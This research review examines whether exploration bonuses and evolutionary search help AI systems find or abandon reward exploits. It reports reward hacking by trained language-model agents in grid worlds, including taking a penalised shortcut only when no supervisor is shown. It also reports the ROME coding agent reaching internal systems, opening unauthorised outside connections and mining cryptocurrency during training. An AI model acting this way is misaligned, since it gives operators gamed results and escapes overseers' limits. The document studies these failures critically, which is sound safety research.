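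In both cases, the repairs changed the evaluator and kept the search for variety. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score. Each evaluator stays fixed for a period so that all agents face the same test. A new evaluator can replace it only by doing better on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator.

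Without those known answers, the search might favour lenient evaluators, since they would score every agent higher. Iacob and colleagues also collect AI-written papers that an old evaluator accepted, and reward new evaluators for rejecting them. With this method, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of AI-written papers, up from 21.8 percent. The panel may have its own weaknesses, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't establish that exploits became rarer.

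### Does the evolutionary machinery matter?

A language model can produce thousands of different programs without an archive. Gideoni and colleagues tested how much ShinkaEvolve's evolutionary components add by comparing it with two simpler methods. In the first, they sampled many independent solutions from the model and kept the best. In the second, they generated programs in rounds, showing the model three randomly chosen programs that had run successfully in the previous round. Neither method favoured high-scoring or unusual parents.

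All three methods used the same family of language models and the same basic problem descriptions, with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. In a separate test on ten other optimisation problems, where every method generated 50 programs, each simple sampling method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

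ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each of the nine mathematical problems because the experiments were expensive, so the small differences there could be due to chance. The results are still good evidence that the extra machinery doesn't reliably raise scores at these budgets.

The problem set-up often mattered more. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known circle packing in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in one of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, where lower values are better, all the methods improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues changed the formulation to allow a wider range of solutions, all the methods reached 0.3482.

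The same could be true of exploits, since an exploit is also a way to get a high score. Suppose one in 1,000 programs the model writes uses a loophole. If the programs are independent, a sample of 2,000 has an 86 percent chance of containing at least one that does. If the loophole gives the highest score, picking the best program will then select it, so sampling and selection can find an exploit without an archive or a preference for novelty.

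An archive could matter more if an exploit takes several steps and the early steps lower the score. The search could keep an unfinished version and return to it later, whereas independent sampling would have to produce the whole exploit at once. A language model can sometimes do this, so the archive's advantage would depend on how complicated the exploit is.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that an archive can help. They compared the full Darwin Gödel Machine with a version that always modified the latest working agent, and the full system did better on both coding benchmarks. On one benchmark, its best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks, up from 20 percent for the starting agent, even though two of the modifications that led to it had lowered the score. However, the version without an archive had to build on its latest working agent even after a bad change. A fairer test of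 the archive would also include a search that kept only the best agent, or one that sampled many changes to the original.

Zhang and colleagues compared performance on coding tests, and Gideoni and colleagues compared the best scores each method reached. Neither comparison counted exploits, and none of the studies discussed here measures how often loopholes appear with and without diversity pressure.

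The comparison by Gideoni and colleagues could be adapted to test whether diversity pressure affects how evolutionary search finds loopholes. Researchers could plant a known loophole in an evaluation function, then run ShinkaEvolve with and without its preference for diverse parents, alongside independent sampling. Each method would need to test the same number of programs. Counting every program that used the loophole, as well as checking the final winner, would show whether diversity pressure affected finding the loophole, keeping it, or both.

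## What happens when language-model agents are rewarded for exploring?

Evolutionary search over programs usually leaves the language model that writes them unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so an exploration bonus can affect both what the model tries during training and how it behaves afterwards. Researchers designed the bonuses described here to raise scores in mathematics, coding or search, and they measured those scores. Two experiments do follow an exploit through training, but in both the model finds it almost at once, so they can show whether exploration helps a model abandon an exploit but are poor tests of whether it leads a model to find one.

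### Varied tokens and surprising text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An entropy bonus applied to each token is the same whichever token the model picks, but a bonus for surprising text is larger when the model picks a less likely one. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The entropy is 0.33 in either case, using natural logarithms. The bonus for surprising text uses the same −log p as the curiosity bonus, applied to the token the model produced, so it is 0.11 for the likely token and 2.30 for the unlikely one.

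In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) based a bonus on this second measure, averaged over all the tokens in a response. They had first tried a bonus based on counts. It used hashing to sort responses into cells by the model's internal summary of each one, and responses in rarely visited cells earned more. Most responses landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts were of little use for distinguishing lines of reasoning.

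Their formula limits the size of the bonus:

total reward = task reward + w × min(|task reward| / 3, average surprise)

The weight w falls during training. With a task reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and with w at 1, the totals would look like this:

| Response | Average surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Correct and unusual | 0.80 | 1.33 |
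| Wrong and familiar | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Wrong and unusual | 0.80 | −0.67 |

Dai and colleagues warn that without a cap on the bonus, a model might learn to write strange, poor answers just to get it, which they describe as reward hacking. With the cap, a wrong answer can never get more reward than a correct one. Another advantage is that confident mistakes lose the most reward.

The cap guards only against exploiting the bonus. A response that tricks the answer-checking program into marking it correct still receives the full task reward plus the bonus. An unusual trick would fall in the second row of the table and score higher than a familiar honest solution, by at most a third of the task reward. This lead would shrink as the trick became familiar. But when every attempt in a group passes, only the bonus separates their rewards, and GRPO's scaling turns even a small difference into a full-sized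 update. This follows from the formula, but Dai and colleagues did not test it.

The researchers tested the bonus on mathematics. Across four sets of competition and textbook problems, it raised the average accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 48.2 to 50.6 percent. The model trained with the bonus improved more slowly at first but later overtook the one trained without it. When the researchers kept the bonus's weight constant instead of lowering it over time, average accuracy was 48.2 percent, the same as with no bonus.

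A second version of the method trains several predictors of the final score and gives the agent a bonus where they disagree. With 16 predictors, average accuracy was 48.6 percent, compared with 46.5 percent for ordinary PPO. Their disagreement fell steadily over training, much as a bonus based on visit counts would.

### Unusual internal states

A bonus for surprising text can reward a rare wording of a common idea. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tried to get closer to the idea itself by using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They average these over a response to get a single list, h, and compare it with the lists from the other attempts at the same problem:

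bonus = hᵀ M⁻¹ h, where M = λI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ

The sum runs over all the attempts in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few other attempts share. Suppose λ is 0.1 and each h is a vector of length 1. If three of four attempts have the same h and the fourth has an h at right angles to it, each of the three gets a bonus of 1/3.1, or about 0.32, and the fourth gets 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

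Tuyls and colleagues also tested the measure without training. They sampled a large pool of responses, used the bonus to pick a varied handful, and then checked whether any were correct. For one 14-billion-parameter model, picking responses this way made checking more than 50 percent more efficient on four of the test sets than picking them at random. This test isolates discovery, because nothing the model finds can change its later behaviour.

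When used in training, the bonus helped mostly when the model had many attempts at a problem. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model trained with the bonus was as likely to solve a problem within 80 attempts as a model trained with plain GRPO was within 256. Its responses were also much less typical of the original model. This is good evidence that the bonus widened the search, although the problems had correct answers and no planted loopholes.

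### Rare answers and the best of several attempts

The answer to many mathematics problems is a single number, so an exploration bonus can be based on how often each number has come up, as the bonus in the cache example was based on a count of reads. Such a bonus treats a wild guess of 43 as new but two quite different proofs that both end in 42 as the same.

Another approach rewards the best of k attempts instead of adding a bonus. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The benefit of a small increase in p is proportional to k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For 16 attempts, this factor is about 15.8 when p is 0.001 and about 0.0005 when p is 0.5. Training therefore strongly reinforces rare successes and has almost no effect on problems that the model already solves half the time. This reduces the pressure on the model to settle on one approach.

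When tasks give partial credit, this objective can also favour unreliable exploits. For example, an honest method might always score 0.6, while a trick scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, roughly the success rate of the Q\*bert bug described earlier. Ordinary training would favour the honest method, because the trick averages only 0.25. But the best of 16 tries at the trick averages 0.99. An operator who uses the model once per task would be much worse off with the trick.

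These methods differ in whether they would notice an agent's first read of the shared cache from the opening example:

| Method | What it rewards | Would the first read earn extra? |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Uncertainty about the next token | No |
| Surprising text | Tokens to which the model gave low probability | Yes, if the command was an unlikely one to write |
| Unusual hidden states | A response that differs internally from the rest of its group | Probably, if the other attempts computed everything |
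| Rare final answers | An answer that has seldom come up | Not if the finished program is the same |
| Best of k attempts | The highest score in the group | No, though a higher score would count |

All five measure what the model wrote or how well it scored, and none directly measures what changed in the agent's surroundings. An agent could therefore reach a new part of a computer system without earning anything for it, or earn a bonus for describing a part it had already visited in new words.

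### Paying for new documents

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* uses a bonus that comes closer to rewarding what an agent finds. An attempt earns an extra 0.1 if it retrieves a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch retrieved. The agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, answers questions by searching ten paragraphs, only two of which it needs. Each search returns one paragraph, and the agent can search up to five times.

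This bonus is calculated from the current batch alone, so a set of paragraphs that the agent has retrieved many times counts as new again whenever it is missing from that batch, and the bonus may never fade. It resembles novelty search without an archive. The reward also has no penalty for searching, and there are more than 600 possible sets of up to five paragraphs. An agent could collect the bonus by reading a few irrelevant paragraphs along with the two it needs.

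The researchers tested the agents on 100 questions that required two linked searches, where the first result supplies the words for the second search. They counted a question as solved if the agent answered it correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

| Agent | Solved | Gained over the untrained model | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77 | | |
| Trained on correct answers only | 81 | 5 | 1 |
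| Trained with the bonus as well | 78 | 4 | 3 |

The smaller gain is weak evidence against the bonus. A memory conflict on a shared computer cluster stopped the bonus run after 700 of its 1,000 steps, and the plain agent had reached only 78 by step 850. The shorter training could explain the whole difference. So could chance, since the gap was three questions and each agent was trained only once.

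The bonus may also have had little room to add variety. In 64 attempts at one question, the untrained model produced about 40 different sequences of searches on average, and the agent trained with GRPO but no bonus produced about 46. GRPO had not narrowed the agent's searches here, although other studies report entropy collapse. Training on worked examples did narrow them, to about 15 different sequences.

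On the five questions that only the plain trained agent solved, its first search was almost the same as the untrained model's. It did better because it picked the right name out of the first result and used it in the second search. Training mostly improved how the model used things it already did. An exploit that a model already tries occasionally would presumably become more common in the same way, without a bonus to introduce it.

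### Two scores in Boat Race

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, published in June 2026, directly tracks exploits during training. It adapts a 2017 set of small test worlds so that a language model can read each map as text and reply with a direction to move. The main worlds of interest have two scores, an observed reward used for training and a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. The model never receives the hidden reward.

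In the Boat Race world, the agent moves around a small circuit and earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can instead earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow tile, much as the boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon.

The researchers used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, in groups of four attempts of up to 50 steps each. Before training, all four models did badly on both observed and hidden reward. The 7-billion model, for example, averaged about −24 observed and −23 hidden. After training, all four went back and forth over a single tile. The two largest reached an observed reward of about +22, but their hidden reward ended near 0, far below the roughly +50 available for completing laps. The 14-billion run stopped before it fully converged because the computing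 budget ran out.

Training therefore created the gap between the two scores without using an exploration bonus. The exploit was easy to find because the arrows are visible on the map and the model only has to step onto one. The researchers blame a lack of exploration. They think the model is competent enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so it never tries a lap and training can't reinforce one.

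That may plausibly explain why the models never tried laps, but finding a lap might not have changed much. A far larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task. Its hidden reward was 48.4, but its observed reward was only 24.1. The trained models got an observed reward of about 22 with the exploit, so laps would have earned them only about 2 points more, which is about how much Qwen3-235B-Thinking's observed reward typically varied between episodes. The study lists a maximum observed reward of about 50, but that figure is an estimate based on the original benchmark, which used a different episode length.

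A model that completed a lap by chance would therefore have had only a weak incentive to repeat it. Boat Race is good evidence that reward training can produce an exploit in models of several sizes, but much weaker evidence about whether better exploration would remove one.

### Asking the model to look elsewhere

The researchers tried an exploration prompt in a different world, Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty. The map shows whether a supervisor is present, and the observed reward includes the penalty only when one is. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, and the third stalled. At 14 billion, the observed reward was about 40 and the hidden reward about 25.

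The new prompt described the model as valuing information gathering. It also included questions about which parts of the grid the model had not yet visited and whether the obvious move was the best one. The model explored more at first, but once it found the shortcut, it settled on the same unsafe route as before. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two, so that it could detect patterns in its own behavior, made no difference.

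This result is unsurprising, because the shortcut gets more observed reward than the longer, safe path when the supervisor is absent. An exploration prompt can get the model to try the safe path but not to keep using it, since training still reinforces whichever path gets more reward. The prompt could still help someone who stopped training early, because the exploit took longer to appear.

An entropy bonus did no better. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models ended up with the same faults as before in every world where they'd had any. With a coefficient of 0.1, they wrote incoherent text and their reward fluctuated widely at large negative values. The researchers tested only these two coefficients, so the results don't show what happens at values in between.

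A third world, Island Navigation, gives a fairer test of exploration. The model should walk to a goal without stepping into water, and the two scores are the same. Most of the models learned to walk into the water. Both the goal and the water end the episode, and the researchers think the models confused the two. Each step also loses a point, so walking into the water early scores better than wandering for a long time. Reaching the goal would have scored about 45, far more than walking into the water, so training would have reinforced that route if a model had found it. One run with a 14-billion-parameter model did find it, but the result did not hold across runs.

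The entropy bonus of 0.01 failed here too, even though a much better strategy was available. This is the study's best evidence that token entropy is a weak form of exploration for agents. The bonus makes each word slightly less predictable, but following a new route requires many steps in the same new direction. A bonus for reaching unvisited squares might have worked much better, but the study did not include one.

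### A query rewriter that stopped copying

*SAGE* has the most encouraging result for using exploration to get a model unstuck. Its query rewriter had fallen into copying its input. The reward measures how well a search engine ranks the relevant documents for the rewritten query. On one set of questions, the original queries scored 0.663 out of 1, while the same model's rewrites before training averaged 0.637. Copying was therefore a safe way to get a decent reward, and earlier prompts had included an instruction to leave a query alone if the model couldn't improve it.

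The researchers compared that cautious prompt with one that encouraged the model to explore different ways of rewriting. They then added a small penalty for copying.

| Set-up | Search score | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious prompt | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Exploration prompt | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Exploration prompt and a penalty of 0.02 | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The prompt cut copying from about 49 to 5 percent of queries, while the search score rose. The penalty removed nearly all the remaining copies but slightly lowered the score, perhaps because some of the original queries could not be improved.

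Two things limit the result. The exploration prompt encouraged alternatives but also dropped the instruction to keep good queries unchanged, so part of the improvement may come from no longer telling the model to copy. The penalty targets one exploit that the researchers already knew about, rather than rewarding novelty in general, and the model can avoid the penalty by changing a single word.

### When exploration offers a way out

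Exploration succeeded with the query rewriter and failed in the grids. The reward for the intended strategy explains part of the difference.

| Case | Which strategy earned more in training | Exploration tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | Good rewrites | Prompt | Copying became rare |
| Boat Race | Laps, but only by about 2 points | Entropy bonus | The exploit stayed |
| Absent Supervisor | The shortcut, when nobody was watching | Prompt; entropy bonus | The prompt delayed the exploit; the entropy bonus changed little |
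| Island Navigation | The goal, by a wide margin | Entropy bonus | Models still walked into the water |

Exploration can lead a model to abandon an exploit only if the model finds a better strategy and training rewards that strategy more than the exploit. Both conditions held for the query rewriter. In Absent Supervisor, training didn't reward the better strategy more, so more exploration couldn't have helped without a change to the reward. In Island Navigation, the reward favored the better strategy, but the model didn't find it. In Boat Race, the better strategy earned only slightly more than the exploit, so the failure there is hard to interpret.

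The same reasoning applies to the shared cache, where reading the answer earned more reward than computing it honestly. A bonus might lead an agent that already reads the cache to try computing the answer again, but the agent would then go back to the cache. If the operator began charging for reads, honest computation could begin to earn more reward, and exploration could then help the agent rediscover it.

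### Knowledge in place of exploration

A model can find a strategy without exploring if it already knows or guesses what to do. In one Boat Race episode, GPT-5-mini, which had not been trained on the task, began stepping between the same two tiles after step 36. It noted in its written reasoning that it had been going back and forth, and it continued. The researchers describe this as an exploit that appears without training. However, the prompt did not mention rewards or the aim of the task. The model may have had no better idea of what to do, especially since it earned far less observed reward than the model that ran laps.

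Another test gives clearer evidence that knowledge helps. The researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which had been doing badly in Boat Race, that its aim was to complete laps. Its average hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, and its observed reward rose from −19.9 to 6.8. The smaller models had never found the strategy of completing laps in training, with or without the entropy bonus. Because the models differed, this doesn't directly compare information with exploration, but the instruction clearly reduced how much the larger model had to search.

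An exploration bonus should also add little to discovery when a model already knows about an exploit. A model that has read about a loophole can try it on its first attempt, however many unusual steps it involves, and would probably try it without a bonus. Teaching a model about an exploit before training is therefore a different experiment from giving it a bonus. Teaching makes that particular exploit more likely from the start, while a bonus helps only if the exploit, or a step towards it, counts as new under the bonus's measure.

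## Has search ever recruited a resource that its designers did not measure?

The shared cache in the opening example is invented, but search and training have used real resources that nobody was measuring. Evolved circuits picked up radio signals, a fusion controller strained the machine it was running, game agents let another program fight their battles, and a coding agent's training servers mined cryptocurrency. None of the accounts describes an exploration bonus, so these cases show what can happen without one, but not what a bonus would add.

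In each case, selection or training favoured using the resource if doing so raised the score. Otherwise, the behaviour may have happened a few times and then faded, or it may have continued by chance.

### A radio in place of an oscillator

An oscillator is a circuit that produces a regular wave. It usually gets its timing from a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains. Large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without any. Bird and Layzell (2002) describe the results in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*.

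A standard evolutionary algorithm wired together ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. For each candidate, the computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, and took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds. The whole measurement lasted 2 milliseconds. The target was 25 kHz (25,000 cycles a second), so a perfect oscillator would complete 50 cycles in that time. The score was:

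score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k is a constant. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target, and the ratio is 1 when the frequency does not vary. A circuit that averaged 20 kHz but varied between 19 and 21 kHz would get about 72 percent of the maximum for the frequency part.

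At 60 Hz or below, the score depended only on the strength of the output, so the 50 Hz hum of the UK mains supply did not count as oscillation. The researchers had therefore foreseen one stray signal in the laboratory and dealt with it.

The first term, a, rewarded any strong output, even noise. Layzell added it because ten transistors almost never start oscillating by chance, as early experiments that rewarded only true oscillation had confirmed. The reward never faded and didn't depend on whether the output was new, so it was reward shaping rather than an exploration bonus.

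Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. But some other circuits that scored well gave only a weak signal, whose frequency jumped about on an oscilloscope. These circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and they were connected to an open switch whose high resistance let the circuit detect very faint signals.

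The scoring did not detect the radios because it covered only 2 milliseconds of output and included no check of where the signal came from. A signal whose frequency drifts by 20 percent over a second drifts by only about 0.04 percent in 2 milliseconds, so it looks almost perfectly steady. Several short measurements spread over a minute would probably have exposed the radios.

The algorithm kept circuits that amplified the radio signals because doing so raised their scores. It favoured high-ranking circuits as parents and carried the best ones over to the next generation. Bird and Layzell don't say how many runs produced a radio, so the rate can't be compared with another method's.

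The radio explanation is very likely correct, but the evidence for it is indirect. The output voltage of many of the non-oscillating circuits rose when someone held a hand near them, which confirmed that these circuits were extremely sensitive to their surroundings. Switching off the nearby computers and measuring the score again would have been a more direct test, but Bird and Layzell don't report doing this.

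### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

Layzell's earlier experiments provide a clearer case. Some circuits used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a path to ground, and they stopped working when Layzell unplugged it. In a simulation of one circuit, putting a resistor in place of the oscilloscope was enough to make the circuit work.

These circuits met the scoring criteria but would have been useless away from the bench. The scores did not reflect this problem because nobody counted the oscilloscope, which was test equipment, as part of the circuit.

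The search probably didn't recruit a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, although some oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged it. When the researchers set up the circuit again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, and failed only if they set the switches in a different order from the original. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuit needed a particular starting condition, such as a stored charge. Unplugging the iron may have disturbed the power supply and upset that condition.

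Bird and Layzell argue that evolution can build truly new sensors only in physical systems, because the programmer of a simulation has to decide in advance what can affect what. That is plausible for sensors, but simulations can contain other resources that nobody planned, such as the integration errors that gave Sims's swimmers extra energy.

### Cells with no wire to the output

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a chip made of small logic cells that a computer can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. It could use 100 cells but had no clock to time the input. This made the task hard, because each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the waves.

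Each circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The scoring formula compared the average output voltage for the two tones, and a bigger difference gave a higher score. Thompson had to adjust this formula because a small quirk in the measuring equipment gave a score to circuits that only passed the input through to the output, and the search couldn't progress beyond them. After the adjustment, these circuits scored zero.

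The search kept 50 circuits at a time and ran for about 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The best circuit then switched cleanly between the two voltages.

Thompson fixed cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no chain of connections leading to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. Fixing one of them reduced performance severely, even though its own output wasn't connected to anything. These cells must have affected their neighbours in some other way, and Thompson suggests the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling (one component's electrical activity disturbing another nearby).

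Of these cases, Thompson's gives the best evidence that an unmeasured resource improved performance. When he removed each cell's influence from a finished circuit and left the rest alone, the circuit performed worse. The cells were still part of the best circuit at the end of the run, so selection had clearly retained them.

The strategy was unintended but not an exploit, since the circuit did its job. But a circuit that depends on the fine physical details of one chip may not work on another. In Bird and Layzell's own oscillators, replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent.

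Thompson writes of letting evolution explore beyond conventional design. He did this by dropping the rules that engineers normally follow to keep digital circuits predictable, which made new solutions possible even though his score did not reward unusual circuits.

### Coils that strained a fusion reactor

A tokamak is a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, in place. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the coils of a tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview with Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, about the project's first success, when the controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds.

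The physicists had doubted that this was possible, and they were also surprised by how it worked. The controller used coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor, so a human engineer would have avoided them. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again because they feared it would eventually break the machine.

The designers knew about the coils and had included them among the controller's possible actions. But the reward did not account for the strain, so the controller could wear out the machine without lowering its score. If the reward had penalized strain, the same strategy might have scored worse than one that used only the intended coils.

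Riedmiller says that using these coils achieved the task the controller was trained for, so using them probably raised its reward. But they can't have been essential, because the team removed them from the controller's actions and retrained it, and the new controller also kept the plasma under control. The interview doesn't compare the two controllers' rewards, but it does show that training had retained the strategy, since the trained controller used it on the real reactor.

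Removing the coils was simpler than penalising strain. A penalty would have required a way to estimate the strain, and it would have had to be large enough that more stable plasma was never worth the damage. But removal worked only because the physicists recognised the problem and the controller could manage without the coils. It would be much harder to remove a resource that nobody has noticed, or one that the agent needs for its ordinary work.

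### StarCraft agents that left the fighting to someone else

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge tests whether separate agents can learn to cooperate in small battles. Each agent controls one unit and can give it orders only within a limited area. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments, rewards rose during training and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight.

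Researchers who watched the battles found that the agents had learned to leave the battle area. This returned control of their units to StarCraft's built-in computer player, which was fairly good at fighting. It fought the battle for them, and the agents got the reward.

The unmeasured resource was the skill of another program, the built-in player. It went unmeasured because the reward depended on the result of the battle, not on who gave the orders. Each time the built-in player won, training made the agents more likely to run out of the area again.

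The agents retained this strategy, since it had become their usual behaviour by the time anyone looked. It was also an exploit, because the researchers wanted to know whether the agents could learn to fight, and these agents avoided fighting.

The units probably didn't need an exploration bonus to find the way out. Units that move at random will sometimes cross a boundary, especially if they start near it, and the built-in player then does the difficult part. Foerster mentions no bonus and says these experiments also had no reward shaping.

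Other experiments in the same challenge did use shaping, and those agents found a different exploit. They were rewarded for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that slowly recharged. Instead of destroying these units, the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again. Both exploits closely fit their rewards, since prolonging the fight earned more reward for damage, whereas the agents that borrowed a better fighter were rewarded for the outcome.

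The researchers solved the first problem by changing the rules at the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over. Like the tokamak team, they removed the resource instead of penalizing its use.

### Cryptocurrency mining on ROME's training servers

ROME is a 30-billion-parameter coding agent that completes software tasks by writing code and running commands. A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained it, running each attempt in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that the training system also restricted each sandbox's network access.

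A firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal systems. Others looked like traffic from cryptocurrency mining, in which people earn digital money by running huge numbers of calculations on computers.

The team first suspected a network misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the agent's logs, the team could see it starting the steps that led to the traffic. In one episode, the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to a machine outside the company's network. The team also found that processors meant for training had been used to mine cryptocurrency.

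According to the paper, none of this was part of any task or needed to complete one. The matching times and the logs are good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic.

It is less clear how the mining began. The agent might have written a mining program or deliberately run one. It might also have run someone else's code without any sign that the code contained a miner, which is possible because many of ROME's training tasks were based on public code repositories. The paper describes the agent as taking the initiative, which favours the first explanation, but readers can't check this because the paper only describes the logs and does not reproduce them.

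### What the team inferred

*Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning. A step is instrumental if it is a means to a further goal, so the mining would have to help ROME complete its tasks, for instance by earning money to pay for more computing power.

The claim that ROME mined cryptocurrency to get more computing power for its tasks has no support in the paper. The paper quotes no reasoning in which the agent gave a purpose for the mining, and it reports that the mining took computing power away from training. This evidence fits "side effect" much better than "instrumental".

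The team also links the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which is plausible but untested. ROME had already trained on a very large amount of code and on records of stronger models using tools, so it may have been capable of the same behaviour before reinforcement learning began. The team could have tested this by giving the same tasks to the model as it was before reinforcement learning and counting how often it did the same things.

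### Could training have reinforced the mining?

*Let It Flow* describes a training method in which an attempt earned a positive reward only if it passed all the tests for its task. Mining cryptocurrency does not help a program pass its tests. But the reward did not penalize using computing power, so an attempt that passed its tests and also mined would have earned the same reward as one that only passed.

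This means that training could have reinforced the mining by accident. The method divides each attempt into chunks, most of which end with the agent using a tool. It then gives each chunk a share of the final reward:

credit for a chunk = γ^d × final reward

Here d is the number of chunks between this one and the end, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that reduces the credit for earlier steps. If γ is 0.95 and the agent starts mining ten chunks before the end of a successful attempt, the mining step gets a credit of 0.60, even though it didn't help.

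Over many attempts, however, this effect should roughly cancel out, because successful attempts without mining also reinforce their own steps, which makes mining less likely. If mining does not affect the chance of success, training does not favour it on average, though it could still become more common through luck in a small number of attempts. If mining slowed the agent's programs enough to make some attempts fail, training would discourage it.

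The paper doesn't report whether the attempts that involved mining earned a reward. It also doesn't count them, so readers can't tell whether they became more frequent. The alerts showed no clear pattern over time, which is weak evidence against a steady increase. Repeated alerts over several runs show that the behaviour was more than a single accident, but not that training was making it more likely.

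The training method in use at the time is also somewhat uncertain. The paper describes the incidents in its section on preparing data, and the team used them to design safety examples for later training. They must therefore have happened before at least part of ROME's final training, possibly under a different version of the method.

The paper does not describe an exploration bonus, and says only that its way of calculating credit could work with intrinsic rewards, a category that includes curiosity bonuses. The method made rare successes easier to find by starting some attempts partway through a solution from an expert model or an earlier successful attempt. But this steers the agent towards solutions already known to work, whereas an exploration bonus rewards unfamiliar ones.

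The team responded by creating tasks with hidden security risks, and example solutions that avoided them, for later training. A penalty for processor time might also have discouraged the mining, but only if it covered the processors that the mining used. A penalty that covered only the processors inside the agent's sandbox, for example, would not have discouraged mining elsewhere.

### Which resources did training keep?

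None of these accounts gives a retention rate, but they do report whether the final circuit, controller or agents still depended on the resource.

| Resource | Did it raise the score? | Did training or selection keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio signals from nearby computers | Very probably | Yes, in some high-scoring circuits |
| Oscilloscope used as a path to ground | Yes, since the circuits failed without it | Yes |
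| Chip cells with no wire to the output | Yes, since fixing them made the circuit worse | Yes, in the best final circuit |
| Tokamak coils meant for another purpose | Probably, though they weren't essential | Yes, until the team removed them |
| StarCraft's built-in player | Yes, since it won battles for the agents | Yes, until the team changed the boundary |
| Processors used for mining in ROME's training | No sign that it did | Unknown, though the mining recurred |

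In every case of retention, the resource helped, or appeared to help, with the task the score measured. ROME is different because the mining had no known connection to its tests. It shows that an agent can use up an expensive resource without being rewarded for it, but there is no evidence that training taught it to.

As far as the accounts show, none of these systems was penalised for using some resources but not others, so they can't show whether penalising the use of one resource would push an agent towards another that isn't penalised. The GenProg programs that slept forever, described earlier, come closer, because their processor time was limited but their waiting time was not.

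To tell whether training reinforced ROME's mining, it would help to know what share of attempts involved mining at the start and end of each training run, and how often those attempts passed their tests compared with other attempts at the same tasks. If mining became more common and the attempts that included it passed more often, training was probably reinforcing it. If it stayed equally rare throughout, the agent was more likely repeating something it could already do.

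## How much could a bonus raise the chance that an unmeasured resource is found and kept?

A simple calculation can show where an exploration bonus could matter, although we can't tell from the accounts of unmeasured resources how much it would add. The numbers in the calculation are illustrative unless we name the experiment they come from.

### How rare the find has to be

Suppose each rollout finds the resource with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N rollouts finds it is:

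chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Let training last for 100,000 rollouts, and let a bonus make the find 20 times likelier in each one.

| Chance per rollout without the bonus | Discovery without the bonus | Discovery with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 18% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The bonus matters most for resources that are rare but not extremely rare. If the chance of finding one is one in a billion per rollout, the bonus makes a find about 20 times likelier, but this only raises the overall chance from 0.01 to 0.2 percent. If the chance is one in 10,000 per rollout, the agent will almost certainly find the resource even without the bonus, which just shortens the average wait from 10,000 rollouts to 500.

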